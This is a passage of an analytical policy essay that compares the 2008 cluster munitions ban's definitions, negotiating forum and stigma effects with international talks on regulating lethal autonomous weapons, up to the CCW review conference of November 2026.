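| Fewer than ten submunitions | Yes, two | No | No, 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes | No | No, 292 g |
| Each detects and engages a single target object | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Yes | Maker claims several safeguards against live duds | No, the mechanism is not electronic |
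| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Maker claims several safeguards against live duds | No |
| Result | Outside the ban | Banned | Banned |

SMArt 155 is a German artillery shell, BONUS is a French-Swedish one, and the Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American bomb. The bomb's maker, Textron, lobbied at the margins of both sets of talks, arguing that a weapon that attacks individual targets and goes inert if it fails should not count as a cluster munition. The bomb was still banned because it did not meet the criteria for the number and weight of submunitions. Sweden's BK-90 and Spain's MAT-120 were also banned, despite their electronic fail-safe mechanisms.

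The CMC's negotiators told campaigners that the opening words were a further safeguard, because one could argue that a weapon was banned if it met all five conditions but still caused indiscriminate area effects. That reading is possible, but the words may simply give the reason for the five conditions without adding a sixth. Borrie considers the words important because they tie the technical criteria to effects on civilians, which in his view separates the treaty from the CCW's approach. The criteria are as technical as anything the CCW discussed, but they had a much greater effect because a weapon had to meet all of them to escape a ban that otherwise applied.

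Some diplomats from countries that stayed away told Borrie that the test favoured European arms makers. He replies in his UNIDIR history that the states in Dublin were satisfied that weapons meeting the test would not cause the harm they were trying to prevent. The test would also have been an implausible way to help European industry, because only three of the participating states (France, Germany and Sweden) had such weapons in production, and many European forces had to destroy stockpiles they had expected to keep for years.

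This answers the charge of a general plan well, but it is less convincing on particular clauses. France wanted the 20-kilogram ceiling so that the ban would not cover its APACHE runway-attack weapon. The United Kingdom insisted on excluding air defence weapons, apparently to protect its Starstreak missile, and Borrie concedes in the thesis that bargaining between states explains at least some of the definition. Austria and some Tee-total states had asked for further reviews of specific weapons, which might have tested whether the exclusions were justified, but the final text did not include these reviews.

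Negotiators also had to make sure the definition covered weapons that did the same thing in another form. In the Vietnam War, American bombers dropped bomblets from large containers fixed inside the aircraft. A B-52 with two of them could release 77,040 small grenades in one run. Because such a container might not count as a munition, a ban on cluster munitions might not have covered the bomblets it released. Jim Burke, an Irish army officer, worried that a ban would make these devices attractive again, so the treaty covers them separately.

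### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

Autonomy is a function that many kinds of weapon can have, and it is harder to inspect than submunitions, which an inspector can count and weigh. A ban with a broad definition would cover defensive systems that armed forces already rely on to stop incoming missiles, and the list of exclusions could become very long.

Most proposals therefore have two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The CCW talks have followed this pattern. Le Poidevin (2026) reported from Geneva in March that 128 states would discuss a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations on both prohibitions and regulations.

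A two-tier treaty splits the category, which Moyes and Nash had opposed. How much that matters depends on which systems the treaty bans. One version would prohibit only systems that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law. A critic would then have to show that a weapon could never be used lawfully, and its owner would need only one plausible counterexample, perhaps a battle at sea with no civilians nearby. Borrie describes the same problem in the CCW, where officers defended cluster munitions with the example of an anti-aircraft gun on a dam above a village, arguing that they would be the humane choice because a large bomb might breach the dam. Nobody can rule out every such scenario. This version would also add little, because a weapon that can never be used lawfully is already illegal.

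Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a different definition of what to ban: autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an attack, and the situations in which forces may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

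The two ICRC prohibitions would need different evidence. Only the developer and the armed force have the test results that show whether a system is predictable, so a treaty would have to require them to prove that it is. Otherwise critics would have to prove it unpredictable without those results. The ban on attacking people works more like Article 2, because it depends on what the weapon is built and used to detect rather than how often it fails. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as a weapon that targets tanks but also kills their crews.

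A legal duty of meaningful human control would put the burden of proof on the user. Each autonomous attack would be unlawful unless its user could show that the required control existed, which makes this the closest option to define-and-ban. The weak point is the standard, because if the force using the weapon decides what control suits the context, it also decides how much it has to prove. Delegates debated the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

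### The GGE's text

By December 2025 the GGE had provisional consensus on some wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The word "combination" helps with the problem that worried Burke in Dublin, because it could cover a system whose targeting software is not inside the missile.

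The list of verbs may be less useful. Article 2 makes the ban broad because a weapon must meet every condition to be exempt, whereas the GGE's wording covers only weapons that find, select and attack targets. Read literally, that wording excludes a system that finds and attacks targets if a person selects them, even by approving one item after another from a list the machine has drawn up.

A draft report followed in July 2026, with the definition in one paragraph and the prohibitions in four others. The ICRC (2026) called the definition "workable and principled" and warned states not to weaken it or narrow its scope. Because the definition bans nothing by itself, a critic would have to show that a weapon met it and then that the weapon fell under one of the prohibitions.

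The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 was more critical, reporting in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control and protection had dropped out. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

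The legal status of the text affects the burden of proof as much as its wording does. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked delegates to delete a phrase that described one set of requirements as "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign wanted those requirements to become legal obligations. Otherwise, a state could ignore them without having to justify itself to anyone. In November, the CCW's review conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the instrument's legal status as unsettled.

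### A sensor that finds its own target

The 2008 ban does not cover SMArt 155 and BONUS, partly because each submunition can "detect and engage a single target object". As it falls, it scans the ground with its sensors and fires if it finds something that matches a vehicle, without anyone approving that particular target. This function helps exclude a weapon from the cluster munitions ban, but a very similar one is part of what makes a weapon autonomous in the GGE's wording of December 2025.

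This is an inference from the two texts. They do not formally contradict each other, because another treaty can still cover a weapon that falls outside the definition of a cluster munition. Negotiators in Dublin were concerned with duds and with explosions across a wide area. A sensor that aims at one vehicle reduces the second problem, but the negotiators were not deciding whether a machine should choose the vehicle.

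The overlap is awkward for any state that wants to use the 2008 treaty as a model and also keep these shells. A ban on autonomous weapons with no exclusions might well cover them. A two-tier treaty like the one the ICRC proposes would probably regulate them rather than ban them, since they attack vehicles, carry two submunitions each and search a limited area for a short time after a gunner has chosen where to fire.

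Article 2 limits the number of submunitions, but not how long they may search or how far they may travel. MacKay's draft had required each submunition to engage a target "within a pre-defined area", but the final text dropped those words. A future submunition could therefore meet all five of the article's conditions and still search a wide area for a target, unless a treaty on autonomous weapons restores the limit.

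## Choosing the forum and going ahead without the major powers

Negotiators in Dublin could settle the definition on their own terms because Norway had moved the issue out of the CCW eighteen months earlier. At the CCW review conference of November 2006, six members, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, proposed talks on a legally binding agreement on cluster munitions. The conference agreed only to have experts meet again to discuss how existing law applied to the weapon and what affected its reliability. On the last day, 25 states jointly called for an agreement, and Norway announced that it would invite willing governments to Oslo.

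### What Norway risked

Norway needed at least some of the European states with large stockpiles to take part, because a treaty among countries that had never owned cluster munitions would have changed very little. It could not be sure they would come. Those governments were also the most likely to ask for exceptions, and many were Norway's NATO allies. Of the 49 states at the Oslo conference, Japan, Poland and Romania declined to endorse the declaration.

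The CCW could also become a rival to the Oslo Process. In June 2007 the United States said it would support negotiating on cluster munitions there, which it had previously opposed. That November the CCW's members told their experts to "negotiate a proposal" that balanced military and humanitarian considerations. Any government that disliked the Oslo Process could then say it preferred talks that included the United States, Russia and China. The Like-minded diplomat called the process "a hell of a gamble", presumably because Norway would have divided the diplomats and gained little if France, Germany and the United Kingdom had all decided to wait for the CCW.

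The American change of position also supports the opposite conclusion. CCW members had refused to negotiate while the CCW was the only forum, but they agreed to negotiate within a year of Norway offering another. The timing doesn't prove that the Oslo Process caused the change, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

### Building support

The Core Group's seven members were Norway, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. None was a major military power, and they came from several regions, which helped them answer the complaint that the effort was a European project. Regional conferences also met between the main ones. At the one in Livingstone, Zambia, in spring 2008, African governments supported a comprehensive ban, which gave the Tee-total states much of their influence in Dublin.

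Borrie writes that the funds Norway and other governments provided for independent research were also important in changing how diplomats discussed the weapon. The M-85 study was one result of this funding.

The CMC brought survivors into the talks as participants to argue their case. A conference of affected states in Belgrade in October 2007 gave them a prominent place. There Borrie first met Slađan Vučković, a Serbian deminer who had lost both arms to a submunition. Handicap International, a charity that works with injured people, organised a group of survivors called the Ban Advocates, who spoke at meetings and lobbied delegations. Officials who had spent years discussing failure rates now had to explain exceptions to people injured by duds.

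At the Wellington conference in February 2008, the Core Group turned this support into a commitment by requiring states that wanted to negotiate in Dublin to endorse a declaration accepting the existing draft as the basis for the talks. The Like-minded states had wanted their amendments in the draft, but the Core Group put the amendments in a separate compendium. Their sponsors therefore had to win support for each change in Dublin.

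Under the Dublin rules, delegates had to seek general agreement but could hold a two-thirds vote if they failed. Nobody called a vote, but the possibility still affected the bargaining, because a government that objected alone could not stop the treaty and had to decide which of its objections mattered most. On 28 May the Irish president of the conference, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, presented the text as a package, and the states adopted it two days later.

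### Was consensus to blame?

Borrie argues that the CCW failed on cluster munitions because some states were unwilling to admit that the weapon did the harm that critics described. He does not regard the consensus rule as the root cause, although people who cite the Oslo Process often say that the rule paralysed the CCW and that the treaty became possible once states had escaped it.

The CCW's record partly supports Borrie. Under the same consensus rule, its members banned blinding lasers in 1995 and adopted the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. They could agree when the main military powers acknowledged the problem and were willing to accept the remedy.

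More evidence came after Borrie's book, when the CCW's talks on cluster munitions ended in November 2011. Another review conference had rejected a draft protocol that the United States strongly backed. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones, with a long transition period for those that did not meet its standards. About 50 states opposed it, many of them members of the 2008 treaty who objected to new international law permitting what they had just banned. This time, supporters of the stronger treaty could use the consensus rule to block a weaker one. Delegates had also worked for four years under a mandate that included the word "negotiate" without reaching an agreement.

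Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic put much more weight on the rule. In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), they urged states to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, either in an independent process like Oslo or in one set up by the UN General Assembly. They wanted states with a common purpose to work to a deadline, with participation open to all and decisions by vote if necessary.

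The two positions are closer than they look. If a government refuses to accept that a weapon is a problem, a majority vote will not change its mind, and it can stay out of the treaty. But the vote prevents it from blocking an agreement among the others. Borrie is therefore probably right about why the CCW failed, and Human Rights Watch about what the willing states could do next. Still, his diagnosis carries a warning for campaigners on autonomous weapons. When Norway left the CCW, it had the evidence from Lebanon as well as a procedure, and these campaigners have no comparable evidence yet.

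### The price of leaving

The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan did not join the 2008 treaty. Many of the states that did expected to keep fighting alongside the United States, and Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom were among those that insisted on protection for their forces. The treaty forbids members to assist anyone in using cluster munitions. Without an exception, a British officer serving in an American headquarters might have committed a crime by helping plan an operation in which American aircraft dropped them.

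The third paragraph of Article 21 makes an exception that lets members and their personnel take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Under the fourth paragraph, a member still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or "expressly request" their use where the choice of munitions is within its exclusive control. In return, members must encourage non-members to join, tell allies what the treaty requires of members, and do their best to discourage use of the weapons.

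Campaigners disliked Article 21, and its wording is loose. An officer who asks for air support without naming a munition has not expressly requested cluster munitions. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in Dublin, resigned from the foreign ministry in 2011 over a draft law that he thought stretched the exception too far. But without the article, several states with important stockpiles would probably not have signed.

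A similar clause for autonomous weapons would be harder to write. A cluster munition belongs to one country's forces, and a commander can at least ask which munition an ally intends to use. But allies increasingly share sensors, data and targeting software, so one country's weapon may select a target using another country's radar data. Negotiators would have to decide whether supplying that data counts as assistance. The phrase "expressly request" would not help much if software assigned the weapon.

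### Does stigma reach non-members?

Borrie argues that a ban can change the conduct of states that never join it. The treaty stigmatises the weapon, which makes using, selling or defending it politically damaging even for governments outside the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made without the main developers would depend on this effect.

The first decade went fairly well. In July 2008, weeks after Dublin, the United States announced that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions with a dud rate of no more than 1%. Congress restricted exports to the same standard. For many years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the only American use that researchers documented was a 2009 strike in Yemen. In 2016 Washington suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia, and Textron announced that it would stop making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. Some of this had other causes, since cluster munitions were not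 much use against the insurgents American forces mostly fought in those years. The stigma also had a limit. In 2017, with no adequate replacement in service, the Pentagon dropped the 2018 commitment.

Other non-members were less restrained. Syrian government forces used cluster munitions repeatedly from 2012. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since invading in February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. Iran fired missiles with submunition warheads at Israel in June 2025.

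In July 2023 President Biden approved the first of several transfers of American cluster munitions to Ukraine, waiving the 1% limit on the dud rate of exported cluster munitions. The Pentagon said the shells had a dud rate of no more than 2.35%, a figure that, like the M-85's, came from tests. Ukraine promised not to fire them into towns, to record where they landed and to clear them afterwards. Several allies publicly opposed the weapon, and some of the shells passed through Germany, a member of the treaty. The assurances suggest that the stigma still affected what the US government felt it had to say, though it did not stop the shipments.

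Members have behaved much better. As of its 2025 edition, Cluster Munition Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, had recorded no use by any member. By the end of 2023, all members that had declared stockpiles had destroyed them, eliminating about 1.5 million cluster munitions and some 179 million submunitions inside them. The treaty had a little over 110 members in 2025.

Lithuania then became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2025. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, but it wanted the option of acquiring them because it feared a Russian attack. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, and Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations under that treaty.

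These departures may weaken Borrie's argument more than the American transfers do. Unlike non-members, who had promised nothing, these governments had accepted the humanitarian case and then decided they could no longer act on it. The stigma seems to work best on states that do not expect to need the weapon soon. Governments that look at Ukraine and conclude they need autonomous drones are unlikely to feel it strongly, although a treaty that regulated most such weapons and banned only a few would be less restrictive than the 2008 treaty.

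### The 2026 review conference

Twenty years later, the campaign on autonomous weapons reached a point similar to November 2006. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 on a new CCW protocol, a binding addition to the convention. Four of the seven had belonged to the Core Group and sponsored the 2006 proposal. By 22 October some 50 states had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). They included France, Germany and Italy, but not the United Kingdom.

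Peru, another former Core Group member, tried to find a compromise. Its ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the mandate, suggested fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Six days later, on 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but China did not, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

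The 163 votes for the resolution are not evidence that 163 governments wanted new law or were willing to negotiate outside the CCW. The resolution asked the CCW itself to negotiate, and an "instrument" can be a text without legal force. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, which is the better guide to how many governments wanted new law halfway through the conference.

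The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia delayed it on the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The United States had long preferred to let each state apply existing humanitarian law through its own controls.

Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the text was weakened on the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half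 past three both had been removed. Some of his account comes from unnamed delegates, but the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

The experts now have two years, and states will decide the legal form at the end. The Swiss foreign ministry said the consensus rule had prevented agreement on a mandate for a binding instrument, although most states wanted one (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). The ministry still called the result a significant step forward, in a passage reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. One diplomat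 from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

| | November 2006 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
| Proposal | Negotiate a binding agreement | Negotiate a binding protocol |
| Sponsors | Six states | Seven states |
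| Declared support | 25 states wanted an agreement | 98 states wanted a binding instrument, by the campaign's count |
| Result in the CCW | Another meeting of experts | Two years to "elaborate" an instrument, legal form undecided |
| Reaction outside the CCW | Norway announced a conference in Oslo at once | No government had announced one by early December |

Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty had far more declared backing than Norway had in 2006, but the CCW also gave them more than it gave Norway, which may make it harder to leave. In 2006 a government could say that the CCW had declined to act, whereas now it would have to explain why it was giving up on a process that had just received a new mandate and that every major military power had agreed to join.

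Russia and the United States can still veto whatever the experts produce, but so can the states that want a treaty. As in 2011, those states could reject a text that they thought would legitimise the weapons it was meant to restrain. They would be in a stronger position to do so if they already had an alternative, as they did in 2011.

### Starting again somewhere else

Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, and Løvold concluded that those serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to try for majority voting inside the CCW first, but the states with most to lose from that change can block it.

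States could also negotiate through the General Assembly, which would not depend on one country to convene the talks, as Norway did for cluster munitions. Any UN member can take part, including the many that have never joined the CCW, and a majority can open talks. Two earlier treaties suggest the range of possible results. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Within days its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour and signed, but never ratified. The 2017 nuclear weapons ban also came out of a General Assembly process. It passed with 122 votes, but every nuclear-armed state boycotted the talks.

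The arms trade case seems the more useful precedent for autonomous weapons, since supporters moved to a vote only after they had worked with the large exporters for years and produced a text. If the CCW's experts have a good draft by 2028 and one or two governments refuse to adopt it, the others could put it to a vote in a similar way. That depends on the draft still being worth adopting, and opponents had already removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate on the last night in Geneva.

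An independent process would be quicker to start and easier for its organisers to steer, but it needs a government willing to pay for it, host it and anger its allies. Norway is an obvious candidate. In October 2026 it called for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations, though it did not sponsor the seven-state proposal. An organiser would also need France and Germany, which have so far supported negotiations in the CCW. Neither has said publicly that it would join talks outside the CCW.
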